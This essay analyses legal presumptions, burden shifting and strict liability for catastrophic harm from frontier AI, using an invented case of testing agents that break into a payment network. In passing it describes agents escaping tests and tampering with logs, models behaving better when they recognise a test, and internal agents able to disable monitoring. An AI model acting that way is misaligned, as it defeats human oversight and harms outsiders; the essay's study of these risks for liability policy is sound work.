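The institute argues in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) that "victims can't prove what they can't see", because a few companies hold the evidence of negligence or defect. Strict liability removes the need for that evidence. The bill also rules out the defense that a model acted autonomously or unexpectedly. It seems to cover an escape during internal testing, since it imposes strict liability for all catastrophic harm that a frontier model causes.

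But victims can't see much of the evidence on causation either, and no clause in the bill makes causation easier to prove. If someone releases a pathogen, the families of the dead must still prove that he used a particular model and that the deaths would not have happened without it. The bill makes all the frontier developers behind a model jointly liable, so claimants don't have to divide responsibility among them, but this helps only after claimants have identified the model.

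The thresholds make causation harder to prove in one respect. If 105 people die in separate incidents over a year, a developer that shows its models did not cause six of the deaths escapes strict liability for the other 99. The bill also doesn't specify how a court should count deaths whose cause is uncertain. Suppose 120 people die and, for each death, there is a 60 percent chance that the developer's models caused it. If the court counts every death that meets the preponderance standard, the total is 120. But the expected number of deaths caused by the models is 72, and if the cases are independent, the probability that the models caused at least 100 is less than one in a million. The legislature should specify which method courts should use.

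The bill does not quantify the infrastructure threshold, so courts would have to decide whether a ten-minute power cut is "significant". The bill also applies only to developers that have used more than 10^26 operations in a training run, and outsiders can usually only estimate how many operations a developer used. A better draft would make the developer prove that it had not exceeded 10^26.

| Proposal | Proof of fault | Proof of causation |
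| --- | --- | --- |
| Hawley and Murphy bill | The claimant must prove a lack of reasonable safeguards and what the developer knew or should have known | Remains with the claimant |
| CLAIM Act draft | Not required | Apparently remains with the claimant |
| AI LEAD Act | The claimant must prove a lack of reasonable care | Remains with the claimant, but a court may allow an inference |
| ARCH Act | Not required if the harm is catastrophic | Remains with the claimant |

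A clause modeled on section 295 could fix the ARCH Act's main weakness. A developer would have to disprove causation if the claimants showed a substantial likelihood that its model had caused the disaster, and if the developer had not given them a usable answer to a reasonable request for its records.

### Damage that no developer could pay for

Strict liability has the least effect on the largest disasters, because a developer cannot lose more than its assets. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) suggests that making companies pay may be one of the strongest incentives to prevent harm, which is plausible when they can afford the damages.

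In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, Weil (2026) calls for changes that would hold AI companies responsible for catastrophic risks. In a 2024 paper, he proposed that courts charge developers for those risks in advance, by awarding punitive damages in cases where the harm is small enough for the developer to pay for. Punitive damages are payments beyond the claimant's loss, which courts normally use to punish especially bad conduct. Weil would allow them even if the developer had not acted maliciously or recklessly. They would be larger when the precautions that prevent the smaller harm would also make a catastrophe less likely.

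Suppose a developer's testing creates a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a catastrophe that would cost $10 trillion. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but a company with $100 billion in assets expects to pay only $10 million of it. The same tests also cause ten small escapes a year, each of which does $5 million of damage. If courts added $99 million in punitive damages to the award for each escape, the company would pay the remaining $990 million a year. It would then have a reason to spend up to the full expected harm on prevention.

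Weil's approach makes good use of evidence from incidents like the attack on Hugging Face. The damage there was modest, but agents that escape, attack outsiders and tamper with their logs could do far more, and better containment would reduce the risk of both kinds of harm. A chatbot that falsely accuses someone is a much less suitable case, because preventing such mistakes would probably do little to prevent a catastrophe.

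Nobody can estimate the probability of a catastrophe with much confidence, though. In the example, the right award in each case would be $9.9 million if the true probability were 1 in 100,000, and $990 million if it were 1 in 1,000. Two juries could make very different awards for the same incident. A legislature could ask an expert panel to publish a single estimate for each kind of incident, which would at least make the awards consistent.

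The U.S. Constitution is also an obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court held that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, and in the example they are about 20 times as large. The Court had allowed a ratio of 526 to 1 in *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost its victim millions. But most potential victims of an AI catastrophe are not parties to the lawsuit, and in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) the Court barred juries from using punitive damages to punish a defendant directly for harming nonparties. A fee on risky tests would avoid these limits and could raise the same amount.

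Weil's proposal would also require new legislation in California, because the state generally allows punitive damages only if the claimant proves malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence. Much of that evidence would be in the developer's internal messages, so a claimant would need even more of its records than she would for an ordinary negligence claim.

Larger awards would also encourage secrecy. In the example, a developer that admits to a small escape would owe $104 million instead of $5 million, about 20 times as much, so it has more reason to keep quiet if nobody else has noticed. The law would need to require reporting and set the penalty for concealment high enough that a developer would expect to pay more by hiding an escape than by admitting it. If only half of concealed escapes came to light, for example, the total bill for concealing one would have to exceed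 $208 million.

Some catastrophes may happen without any smaller incident first. A model might behave well until it was able to do enormous damage, or the first person to use it for a biological weapon might succeed. Courts would then have no earlier case in which to award punitive damages. Requiring developers to carry insurance, which Weil also supports, could still help, because an insurer might refuse to cover a dangerous test or charge more for it before anything had gone wrong. But insurers also have limited assets, so they would protect the public from the largest risks mainly by inspecting developers' precautions.

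## Setting the rebuttal and avoiding unfair or useless presumptions

Once a claimant has proved the facts that trigger the presumption, the result depends on what the developer must do to rebut it. Drafters must decide which burden shifts, how convincing the rebuttal must be, what evidence counts, and who may check that evidence. A mistake in any of these decisions can undermine the presumption even if its trigger is well chosen.

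### How strong the answer must be

If a presumption of fault shifts only the burden of production to the developer, as on Thayer's view, testimony from one credible engineer can defeat it. Shifting the burden of persuasion makes rebuttal harder, and requiring clear and convincing evidence makes it harder still.

| What the developer must do | At-fault developers that lose | Blameless developers that lose | Wrong results |
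| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Offer some credible evidence | 35 of 700 | 0 of 300 | 665 |
| Persuade the jury by a preponderance | 630 of 700 | 60 of 300 | 130 |
| Persuade the jury by clear and convincing evidence | 686 of 700 | 150 of 300 | 164 |
| Persuade the jury by a preponderance, when the law demands an explanation of the model's behavior | 630 of 700 | 210 of 300 | 280 |
| Nothing, because the presumption is conclusive | 700 of 700 | 300 of 300 | 300 |

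These figures are made up, and they assume the claimant has no evidence beyond the trigger. In the second row, 80 percent of blameless developers can prove their case and 10 percent of careless ones fool the jury. In the fourth row, only 30 percent of blameless developers succeed, because most can't explain why their model acted as it did. The result is almost the same as allowing no rebuttal.

*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) describes rebuttable presumptions for opaque AI systems as part of a wider move toward stricter liability. That description is accurate if defendants have no practical way to rebut the presumption. A legislature that wants strict liability should enact it openly, because otherwise the parties would spend years arguing about precautions that cannot change the result.

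A fairer rebuttal would concern what people did, because a careful company can prove that without understanding its model's weights. A developer might have to prove, for example, that it had inspected the test environment within the previous 30 days, that an independent monitor was running, and that staff stopped the agents within 10 minutes of the first alert.

The burden can vary by element. As with section 295, the burden of persuasion suits facts that a developer can look up, such as the source of an attack. A lighter burden is fairer for other facts.

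The law should also give more weight to records made before the dispute than to later testimony. A developer whose agents have altered its logs could still rebut the presumption if it had kept copies the agents could not reach. Otherwise, it would have to show that it had taken other reasonable precautions against tampering. A model's explanation of its behavior should count for little, because models can generate plausible explanations that have nothing to do with what caused the behavior.

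### Inspection in confidence

A developer's honest answer may contain information it should not publish, such as the weak points of its containment system or prompts that make a model describe how to build a pathogen. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 706, a judge can appoint a neutral expert who reports to both sides and can be cross-examined by either. In most civil cases, the parties share the cost as the judge directs. American judges seldom appoint such experts, but they would suit narrow questions about AI, such as whether a developer's network logs show any connection to the victim.

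German judges have gone further in patent disputes, using a method named after the Düsseldorf courts. Before suing, a patent owner who suspects a rival of infringement can ask for a neutral expert to inspect the rival's premises. Her lawyers may see the expert's report but must keep it secret, even from her, until the judge has considered the rival's objections. A similar procedure could help a hacking victim who is unsure which developer to sue.

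Closing a hearing is harder. In *NBC Subsidiary v. Superior Court* (1999), the Supreme Court of California held that the public generally has a right to attend civil trials. A judge may exclude the public only to protect an overriding interest, and only as far as necessary. Keeping instructions for making a pathogen secret would surely qualify, but sparing a company embarrassment about its safety record would not. Excluding the claimant's lawyers as well would be much worse, because nobody in the room would then have a reason to challenge the developer's evidence.

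Accredited auditors can inspect a developer before any dispute begins. Ramakrishnan suggests that developers who lose a lawsuit should pay extra damages if they had not hired competent, independent outsiders to investigate the relevant risks. After a catastrophe, he would consider making their directors and officers personally liable for the same failure. These penalties would encourage inspection without treating the auditor's report as proof that the developer was careful.

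### What the Constitution allows

Mary Henderson's husband died when a train hit his truck at a crossing near Tunnel Hill, Georgia. A state law presumed that a railroad was negligent whenever its trains injured someone, unless the railroad proved it had taken care. Henderson alleged that the "practically blind engineer" could not see the truck in time, and that the crew saw it and sped up. The trial judge told jurors to presume that every allegation of negligence was true unless the railroad showed otherwise, and Henderson won.

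In *Western & Atlantic Railroad v. Henderson* (1929), the US Supreme Court held that Georgia's presumption of railroad negligence violated due process. A presumption needs a "rational connection" between the fact proved and the fact presumed, and a crossing collision alone does not show whether the railroad, the driver, both or neither was careless. The Court also objected that jurors could weigh the presumption itself against the railroad's witnesses. It distinguished *Turnipseed* (1910), where it had upheld a similar Mississippi law after a derailed car fell on a railroad foreman, because Mississippi's presumption ended as soon as the railroad produced contrary evidence.

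In *Dick v. New York Life* (1959), the Supreme Court applied a North Dakota rule that made an insurer persuade jurors that a death was suicide. *Henderson*, read alone, seems to forbid presumptions that shift the burden of persuasion, but the committee that drafted Federal Rule of Evidence 301 thought *Dick* had settled any doubt that such presumptions are allowed in civil cases. The presumption still needs a rational connection between the proven fact and the presumed one.

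That test is not very demanding, as the US Supreme Court's *Usery v. Turner Elkhorn Mining Co* (1976) shows. Twenty-two mine operators challenged the black lung presumptions, which depend partly on how long a miner worked. They argued that a rule based on years ignored how dusty each mine had been. Justice Thurgood Marshall answered that past dust levels were hard for a miner to prove, and that Congress could choose a rougher measure. For the 15-year presumption, Congress had testimony from the Surgeon General that the disease became steadily more common after about 15 years underground.

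The Court also upheld a rule that officials could not deny a claim solely because an X-ray was negative. Autopsies had often found the disease where X-rays missed it, so Congress could decide "which side should bear the burden of the unreliability". An AI law could similarly bar a developer from rebutting a presumption with clean safety test results alone, because models sometimes recognize a test and behave better during it.

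In *Usery*, the Supreme Court even upheld an irrebuttable presumption that miners with the most advanced form of black lung were totally disabled, because Congress could have awarded them benefits outright. But the Court read one strict limit on rebuttal evidence as binding only the government, so it did not decide whether Congress could have imposed that limit on the mine operators.

A law that presumed fault whenever an intrusion happened while a developer's agents were running would resemble the Georgia statute in *Henderson*. One that presumed fault only if the developer had ignored an alert or lacked a monitor would be much safer constitutionally, especially if lawmakers had collected incident data first. *Henderson* also requires "a fair opportunity to repel" the presumption. A developer that could escape liability only by explaining billions of weights might argue that it had no such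 opportunity.

### Presumptions that protect the maker

Some presumptions favor the manufacturer. Texas courts presume that a drug company is not liable for inadequate warnings if the FDA approved them. New Jersey has a similar presumption. Michigan went further in 1995 and barred nearly all product liability suits over approved drugs, but it repealed that law in 2023. Supporters of such rules argue that expert officials have already examined the evidence, so a jury should hesitate to second-guess them.

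In 2025, California State Senator Jerry McNerney proposed SB 813, under which the attorney general would have approved private organizations to set AI safety standards and certify developers that met them. An early version of the bill would have made courts presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care if someone sued it over an injury or property damage. This presumption could attract developers that would otherwise refuse outside scrutiny. The legislature did not pass the bill that year.

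The value of a certificate as evidence of care depends on how well the certifier separates careful developers from careless ones. If half of defendant developers were careless, and a strict certifier approves 90 percent of careful developers and 10 percent of careless ones, then 90 percent of certified defendants were careful. If a lax certifier approves 95 percent and 70 percent, the figure falls to 58 percent. Courts would then be presuming care based on a certificate that hardly distinguishes the two groups.

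Certifiers that depend on the companies they certify for business have a reason to be lax. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. The auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, but 59 percent did. The researchers then randomly assigned auditors to some plants, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a plant complied, and the plants cut their pollution. A law like SB 813 should copy this arrangement, because otherwise private certifiers would compete for developers' business.

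Even a conscientious certifier can be fooled. The French company PIP filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone and hid it from inspectors. TÜV Rheinland, the German firm that certified PIP's quality controls, visited eight times between 1998 and 2008, always announcing its visits in advance. It never examined the company's business records or tested the implants. An AI developer could similarly show an auditor a weaker model, or switch on safeguards that it normally leaves off.

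Texas lets a claimant overcome the presumption by proving that the company withheld or misrepresented important information it had to give the FDA. But the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001) that people cannot sue a company under state law for defrauding the FDA, because policing such fraud is the agency's job. In *Lofton v. McNeil* (2012), a federal appeals court applied that reasoning to the Texas exception, holding that the family of a man who died of a severe reaction to ibuprofen could not use it unless the FDA itself had found fraud. Another appeals court had reached the opposite result for Michigan's law.

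The rule in *Lofton* makes the victim depend on an agency that may not know anyone deceived it. If Congress creates a federal certifier for AI, the statute should state expressly that injured people can prove in court that a developer misled the certifier. In 2018, New Jersey's Supreme Court added another useful exception, which lets a claimant rebut the presumption with clear and convincing evidence that the company knew, or should have known, of a serious new hazard and failed to update its label. An AI certificate should also lose its effect after a serious incident or a major change to the model.

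### The Post Office Horizon prosecutions

British courts have already presumed that software works. From 1999 the Post Office installed Fujitsu's Horizon accounting system in branches across the country. When Horizon showed money missing, the Post Office often prosecuted the sub-postmaster who ran the branch. Hundreds were wrongly convicted because of faults in the software, as SCL's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* (2025) recounts.

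Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on a computer record to show that the computer was working properly. Parliament repealed it because lawyers found it burdensome. Courts then fell back on a common law presumption that a computer worked correctly unless there was evidence otherwise. The presumption is rebuttable, as Mason (2025) notes in *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, but sub-postmasters could not inspect the system they needed to challenge.

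Seema Misra ran a branch in West Byfleet, Surrey, where Horizon showed a shortfall of about £74,000. Fujitsu kept a log of known errors throughout this period, but judges refused her lawyers' repeated requests for more data about the system's faults. A jury convicted her of theft in 2010, and she went to prison while pregnant. In a civil case brought by 555 claimants, most of them sub-postmasters, a High Court judge found in 2019 that bugs could cause false shortfalls and that Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts remotely. The Court of Appeal cleared Misra and 38 others in 2021, and Parliament overturned hundreds more convictions by statute in 2024.

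The existence of a computer record was poor evidence that the record was accurate, and the presumption benefited the party with better access to the proof. The same could happen in an AI case if a developer's monitoring software reported that the developer's agents had never accessed the victim's network, and the court presumed that the software had worked.

The presumption still applies despite the scandal. In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) asked for views on changing it in England and Wales. In September 2026, the call for evidence was still listed only as closed, so the ministry had apparently not published a response.

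PROBabLE Futures, a British research project on AI in criminal justice, argues that going back to section 69 would not be enough. It considers both the old rule and the presumption outdated because police now use systems with probabilistic outputs, and even generative AI that drafts witness statements. In 2021, Mason and eight other lawyers and computer scientists proposed that anyone relying on computer evidence should first disclose the system's known bugs, how its operators handle errors, and its security audits. An AI law should adopt the same condition, so that no developer benefits from a presumption about its own systems until it has disclosed the relevant records.

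### Who can prove it more cheaply

The economists' case for burden shifting comes mainly from a model that Bruce Hay and Kathryn Spier published in 1997. In the model, a claimant who has the burden pays for proof when her allegation is true, and a defendant who has it pays when the allegation is false. If *p* is the chance that the allegation is true, courts can keep the total cost down by giving the defendant the burden when *p* times the claimant's cost exceeds (1 − *p*) times the defendant's.

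A developer might prove for $20,000, with a time-stamped record, that it carried out a required shutdown drill, while a claimant might need $500,000 of document requests and expert work to prove that it didn't. If 20 percent of developers skipped the drill, the average cost per case is $100,000 if the claimant has the burden (0.2 × $500,000) and $16,000 if the developer has it (0.8 × $20,000). The claimant should have the burden only if fewer than about 4 percent of developers skipped the drill.

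A claimant may argue that more safety training would have prevented an attack. If the developer would have to spend $50 million retraining the model to find out, and the claimant's expert could give a useful opinion for $2 million, the claimant should usually keep the burden on that question. Shifting it merely because the developer "has the evidence" would be a mistake, since the developer does not have that evidence either.

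Under the model's assumptions, whoever is right can prove it and the rule does not affect who sues. In practice, an easier burden would attract weaker claims. The added expense is small if a developer can answer each claim with a $20,000 record, but large if each answer takes a month of engineers' time. Confidential inspection also lowers the claimant's costs, so a court that grants it early may not need to shift the burden.

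### The case for ordinary negligence

Ramakrishnan thinks negligence should remain the main basis of liability for frontier AI, partly because developers do not capture all the benefits of their models. If hacking tools become common, for example, releasing a strong model might help defenders more than attackers. A jury deciding negligence can consider that benefit, whereas strict liability makes the developer liable for every attack regardless of the benefit.

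Another reason is insolvency. In his example, a developer has $5 billion in assets and a catastrophe would cost $200 billion. Basic precautions cost $10 million and leave a 1 percent risk of catastrophe, advanced ones cost $50 million and leave 0.5 percent, and comprehensive ones cost $200 million and leave 0.1 percent. Under strict liability, the company can lose at most its $5 billion. Adding its expected loss to the cost of the precautions gives totals of $60 million, $75 million and $205 million, so a selfish company chooses the basic ones. If a jury would excuse the company for taking the advanced precautions, their total falls to $50 million and the company chooses them instead.

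He is right about this, but his numbers also show the limits of negligence. The comprehensive precautions would cost another $150 million and reduce the expected harm from $1 billion to $200 million. The company still wouldn't buy them, even if doing so guaranteed that it would never be liable.

A presumption of negligence can preserve the incentive that Ramakrishnan wants, if careful developers can rebut it. In his example, the company will choose advanced precautions over basic ones only if they give it more than a 60 percent chance of persuading jurors that it was careful, assuming that basic precautions never would. He accepts inferring negligence from a malfunction, which is a modest version of the presumption, and describes shifting the burden of persuasion as a more aggressive option.

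He considers the objection that claimants who can rely on an inference will have less reason to look for evidence of misconduct. The early chatbot suits suggest that claimants will keep looking for it, because it can lead to punitive damages. Adam Raine's parents, for example, alleged that OpenAI had rushed safety testing.

More worryingly, he argues that any liability can backfire once a company faces ruin. A developer that expects to lose everything in court may race to build a more powerful model, hoping to earn enough to survive. This problem remains whichever side bears the burden of proof, so a regulator would need the power to stop dangerous work during the lawsuit.

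### The case for narrower liability

In *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, Dean Ball (2025) worries that broad liability would end the freedom that made American software so innovative. He would prefer businesses and AI companies to divide most risks by contract, perhaps with AI systems negotiating the terms, in return for protection from tort suits. He also considers protecting companies that follow industry best practices or accept a central regulator.

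A reader objected that the central question is what a careless developer owes to injured people who never signed a contract. Ball had suggested that contracts could include compensation for third parties. But two companies negotiating a contract have little reason to provide for third parties, so lawmakers would have to set the minimum. Ball concedes that his contracts would not suit catastrophic risks, for which he suggests collective insurance or technical standards. His argument is therefore much stronger against presumptions for ordinary business disputes than against a narrow presumption for attacks on third parties.

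Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, warns that strict liability could curtail the development of open-weight models. A presumption that applied whenever a developer lacked logs of how people had used its model could do similar damage, because it would cover everyone who publishes weights, however careful. The trigger and the rebuttal should instead concern records the developer could have made before release, such as its tests for dangerous abilities and its reasons for publishing. A developer could then argue that the benefits to defenders justified the release.

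Many small developers build on another company's model and have never seen its training records. The burden of proving each fact should therefore fall on the company that can produce the evidence. A startup would account for the tools and instructions it added, and the original developer for the tests it ran on the underlying model. Small companies could also use standard record formats and a publicly funded inspector, so that rebutting a false claim would not cost more than settling it.

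## One incident under each legal device

In an invented case, AI agents break into a network that handles card payments for shops and banks across Illinois. Payments fail for nine hours on a Saturday, and the company that operates the network loses $40 million. It sues a frontier developer that was testing hacking agents that weekend. The developer has the test logs and refuses to hand them over, so the operator has to rely on outside evidence:

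- The intruders connected from a data center where the developer rents computers, but other companies rent computers there too. The chance that the developer's model was the source is 0.6.
- The developer had promised to run such tests only with an independent monitor, and a former employee has heard that it sometimes didn't. If its model was the source, the chance that it was at fault is 0.5.
- The operator had installed a software update of its own an hour before the failure. If the developer's agents got in, the chance that they caused the loss, and not the update, is 0.7.

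To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that a monitor would have stopped the agents, so if the developer was at fault, its fault also caused the intrusion.

In 100 hypothetical cases with exactly this evidence, somebody else's model was the source in 40. In another 30, the developer's model was the source but the developer had been careful. In 9, the developer had been careless but the operator's own update caused the failure. The developer carelessly caused the loss in only the remaining 21 (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.21).

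### Whether jurors should multiply

Courts usually test the elements of a claim one by one, so the operator may need only a little help to win even when the whole claim has a 21 percent chance of being true. In *Conjunction of Evidence and Multivalent Logic*, Cornell law professor Kevin Clermont argues that the law clearly tells jurors to do this and not to multiply the elements' probabilities. He defends the practice with a form of logic in which a claim is as strong as its weakest element. In *Common Sense on Standards of Proof*, he adds that most law professors see nothing odd in the practice until someone shows them the multiplication.

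In *The Conjunction Problem and the Logic of Jury Findings*, Schwartz and Sober (2017) doubt that the law is so clear. They read the standard civil jury instructions of 47 American jurisdictions. Only 11, including Illinois, told jurors to find for a claimant who had proved each element separately. The other 36 left jurors room to consider the claim as a whole, and 18 of those expressly applied the burden of proof to the whole claim. Even so, Schwartz and Sober found that juries almost never multiply probabilities.

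They also argue that people exaggerate the gap between the two methods by treating the elements as unrelated. Evidence that staff had left a network connection open, for example, would make it more likely both that the developer was careless and that its model was the source. The figures in the payment case already account for this, because each is conditional on the earlier elements being true. Such a claim is therefore true 21 percent of the time, regardless of Illinois's jury instructions. To reach 50 percent overall, a claimant with three elements would have to prove each to about 79 percent.

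### What each device changes

| Device | Source | Fault or defect | Causation | Who wins if the developer files no evidence | Chance that everything the operator needs is true |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary burdens | Passes (0.6) | Fails (0.5) | Passes (0.7) | Developer | 21% |
| Adverse inference on fault | Passes (0.6) | Passes (0.67) | Passes (0.7) | Operator | 28% |
| Presumption of defect | Passes (0.6) | Passes by presumption | Passes (0.7) | Operator | 21% |
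| Presumption of causation | Passes (0.6) | Fails (0.5) | Passes by presumption | Developer | 21% |
| Full shift of the burden of persuasion | Developer fails to disprove it | Developer fails to disprove it | Developer fails to disprove it | Operator | 21% |
| Strict liability | Passes (0.6) | Not needed | Passes (0.7) | Operator | 42% |

The table follows the Illinois method, and it assumes that the chance of a defect is also 0.5.

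Under ordinary burdens of proof, the operator loses only because it fails to prove fault, since evenly balanced evidence does not meet its burden. The developer has little reason to file anything about its tests, because an honest answer might be enough to prove fault.

Under an adverse inference, a developer's refusal to produce its logs counts as evidence against it. If careless developers refuse twice as often as careful ones (a likelihood ratio of 2), a refusal raises the probability of fault from 0.5 to 0.67. The developer's best response is to produce the logs under a protective order.

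The judge should not count one refusal three times. Applying the same ratio separately to source, fault and causation would raise their probabilities to 0.75, 0.67 and 0.82, and that of the whole claim to 41 percent. But if developers who carelessly caused the loss refuse twice as often as everyone else, the probability of the whole claim rises only to 35 percent.

A presumption of defect would also satisfy the weakest element of the operator's case, if the operator could bring a product liability claim. If the presumption shifts only the burden of production, the developer can rebut it with credible testimony from an engineer, which puts the operator back at 0.5 on that element. The developer might not need that testimony, because it can reply that it was testing the agents and never sold them. In Europe, the operator could not use the new product liability rules because it is a company.

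A presumption of causation would not help the operator here, because the operator can already prove causation. The European Union's withdrawn AI Liability Directive would also have required the claimant to prove fault, as *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (2023) notes. The presumption would matter if the operator's own update were the more likely cause and the chance of causation were only 0.4.

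If the whole burden of persuasion shifts, the developer is liable unless it disproves an element of the operator's claim. If no developer files any evidence, all 100 imagined developers are liable, including 79 that did not carelessly cause the loss. Good records would greatly reduce that number. Suppose 36 of the 40 developers that were not the source can prove it with network logs, and 24 of the 30 careful ones can prove their care with monitoring records. Of the 40 developers still liable, 21 carelessly caused the loss and 19 did not.

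The outcome under this device depends heavily on whether jurors judge each element separately or the claim as a whole. If they had to judge the claim as a whole, the developer could point to the 79 percent chance that at least one element is false. It would then win without opening its logs, even though it carried the burden of persuasion. A statute that shifts the burden should therefore name the elements to which the shift applies.

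A narrower shift would be enough for this operator. *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (2019), a report for the European Commission by the independent Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, recommended reversing the burden of proving fault when meeting it would be disproportionately difficult or expensive. Victims would generally still have to prove what caused their harm. Courts could make this easier after weighing factors such as how likely the technology was to have contributed to the harm and whether anyone could trace its workings afterwards.

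Strict liability removes fault from the case. Illinois could impose it by passing the ARCH Act, if a nine-hour failure counts as a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The developer could then dispute whether the failure met that threshold, whether its model was the source, and whether the operator's update was responsible. If network logs again cleared 36 of the 40 developers whose models were not involved, 64 would remain liable. The models of 42 of them would have caused the loss, though half of those 42 developers had been careful. Strict liability is therefore more accurate by its own standard than the full burden shift is by its own, but only because it is easier to decide a case without deciding fault.

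### A defense that no presumption answers

The developer's strongest reply may be the economic loss rule, which doesn't concern evidence. Under this rule, American courts often refuse to let people recover purely financial losses in tort. In 1992 the Chicago River broke into a tunnel and flooded downtown basements. The Illinois Supreme Court held in *In re Chicago Flood Litigation* (1997) that businesses could not recover for lost revenue alone, but it let those whose perishable stock had spoiled pursue their claims. The payment operator would want to show that the agents had damaged its equipment or perhaps its records, and it might recover little for lost fees.

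The same rule applied when Delta Air Lines sued the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike over a faulty software update. In May 2025 a Georgia judge let Delta pursue claims of gross negligence, according to Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025). But Delta lost other major claims because of the rule, as Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta's $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* explains. A claim of computer trespass also survived, and the payment operator might try one too, since the agents entered its computers without permission. Unlike Delta, the operator has no contract with the developer, so it faces no agreed cap on damages but cannot sue for breach of contract instead.

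### When the source is less certain

Suppose the data center's owner reveals that a second developer was testing similar agents there, and the chance that the first developer's model was the source falls to 0.4. The operator would then lose under strict liability, the presumption of defect and the adverse inference on fault, because each requires the operator to prove the source.

The most useful device is now one modeled on section 295 of the Patent Act, which would shift the burden of proof on source to the developer. A 40 percent chance would probably count as a substantial likelihood, and the operator has already tried to get the logs. The developer could respond with a record of its network traffic. An adverse inference might also work if the judge applied it to the question of source, since a likelihood ratio of 2 would raise the probability from 40 to 57 percent. With either device,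 the operator would still need help proving fault.

The Expert Group suggested another solution for companies that supply parts of one system. If a victim can show that some part caused her harm in a way that creates liability, but not which part, she could recover everything from any of the companies. Suppose there is a 0.4 chance that the developer's model was responsible and a 0.25 chance that it was a partner's tool, sold as part of the same package. The chance that one of the two was responsible is then 0.65, so she could recover everything from either company. The rule would not help her against two rivals who only rented computers in the same building.

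### When nobody made any logs

In this variant, the chance on source is again 0.6, but the tests left no logs. The developer may not have planned this. According to Boone, Bonta's complaint notes that OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally could disable monitoring. An adverse inference now has little basis, because the developer is not withholding evidence and has not destroyed any.

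The operator needs a law that required the logs. The Expert Group proposed one under which a missing log creates a rebuttable presumption that whatever the log would have helped to prove is true. In its example, two self-driving cars collide after exchanging signals about which should go first. If one owner cannot or will not produce her car's record of the signals, the court presumes that her car told the other to go first and then went anyway.

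In the payment case, a missing record of alerts and monitoring would establish fault, the only element the operator still needs to prove. The developer could rebut this with other evidence, such as the monitoring company's records. The proposal is more flexible than the European Union's current product rules, which presume only a defect when a product lacks legally required logging. But a court should presume only what the particular log would normally show. If one missing file established source, fault and causation together, the developer would be liable on a claim that is still only 21 percent likely.

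The Expert Group thought requiring logs was sensible for self-driving cars but not for a talking doll, because recording children's conversations would do more harm than good. Tests of hacking agents are much closer to the self-driving car case.

### When a stranger altered an open model

Suppose instead that the developer published the model's weights, and a stranger retrained the model to be better at hacking and ran it on his own computer. The police have recovered his version. The developer has no logs of the attack, and anyone can download the original model and test it.

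It is now also uncertain whether the original model could have broken into the network without the retraining. If jurors think the chances are even, the probability that the developer's own work caused the loss falls from 0.7 to 0.35. The most useful device is now requiring the developer to prove that the retraining was responsible, as in the Future of Life Institute's model bill. Even chances are not enough to prove this, so the probability stays at 0.7.

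The developer could reply by testing both versions on a copy of the network. If the altered model broke in 60 times out of 100 and the original only twice, most jurors would blame the stranger who altered it, although under the bill the developer would also have to show that it could not reasonably have foreseen the change. The dispute over fault would then be about the decision to publish the model. An adverse inference could still help the plaintiff on that question if the developer withheld the tests it ran before release.

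### The 2022 study of three accidents

*Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* (Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues, 2022), an early study from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, examined the burden of proof in individual AI accidents. The hypothetical accidents involved a street-cleaning robot, a delivery drone and robots that taught social skills to autistic children. The researchers chose machines that companies were already testing in realistic conditions, and victims who had no contract with the company and no insurance to cover the harm. For each accident, they listed the possible causes and defendants, then asked what an expert could prove even if the defendant handed over its documents and logs.

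A cleaning robot hits a baby stroller parked in front of an advertising banner of similar colors. An expert might find that the stroller was missing from the robot's list of detected objects and that nobody had jammed the sensors, which could be enough for an initial case. But the expert could not rule out that the stroller's brake was off and the stroller had rolled into the robot. The company might also show that the robot would have stopped in slightly different light.

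The drone strikes a child who runs toward it as it lands. If the drone has separate systems for seeing, planning and steering, an expert with good logs may be able to reconstruct the accident. If a single model turns camera images directly into rotor speeds, the expert may find only a correlation. In the school, it would be hard to rule out the behavior of the children or their supervisors as the cause.

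Fernández Llorca and colleagues concluded that the law should make proof easier for victims, but they left open how. Their accidents illustrate why we shouldn't expect too much from disclosure. In the payment case, a court could probably tell from the logs whether the developer's agents reached the network and whether a monitor was running, but it might not learn why the agents attacked the network. The developer could also raise an equivalent of the defense about slightly different light by rerunning its agents 99 times without an escape. A judge should give that little weight as evidence of care, because a careless developer's agents may also behave well most of the time.

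The study deliberately left out harm from software alone and suggested a formal model of the arguments as future work. The European Union's product rules have since addressed software harm for individuals, but they do not supply a formal model. They also let courts presume a defect or causation when proof remains excessively difficult after disclosure. The expert examining the drone is in almost exactly that position. The study also did not have to deal with an unknown source, because everyone could see which robot had hit the stroller.

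It also described a limit of strict liability that applies to the payment case. A company that has to pay victims without proof of fault will probably try to recover the money from its AI supplier, and the two may still have to argue about fault or defect. If shops won compensation from the payment operator, the operator would face the same problem of proof when it tried to recover the money from the developer.

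### A checklist for drafters and judges

1. Check that the claimant can sue for this kind of loss. No presumption would have helped the payment operator recover fees that the economic loss rule excludes.
2. Estimate each element from the outside evidence, and find the ones that fail. Choose a device for those elements only.
3. Find out whether the developer is withholding the record, has lost it or never made it. Order production of a record that exists, and consider an inference if the developer refuses. For records that nobody made, a legislature has to create the duty in advance.
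4. Put the burden on whoever can look up the answer.
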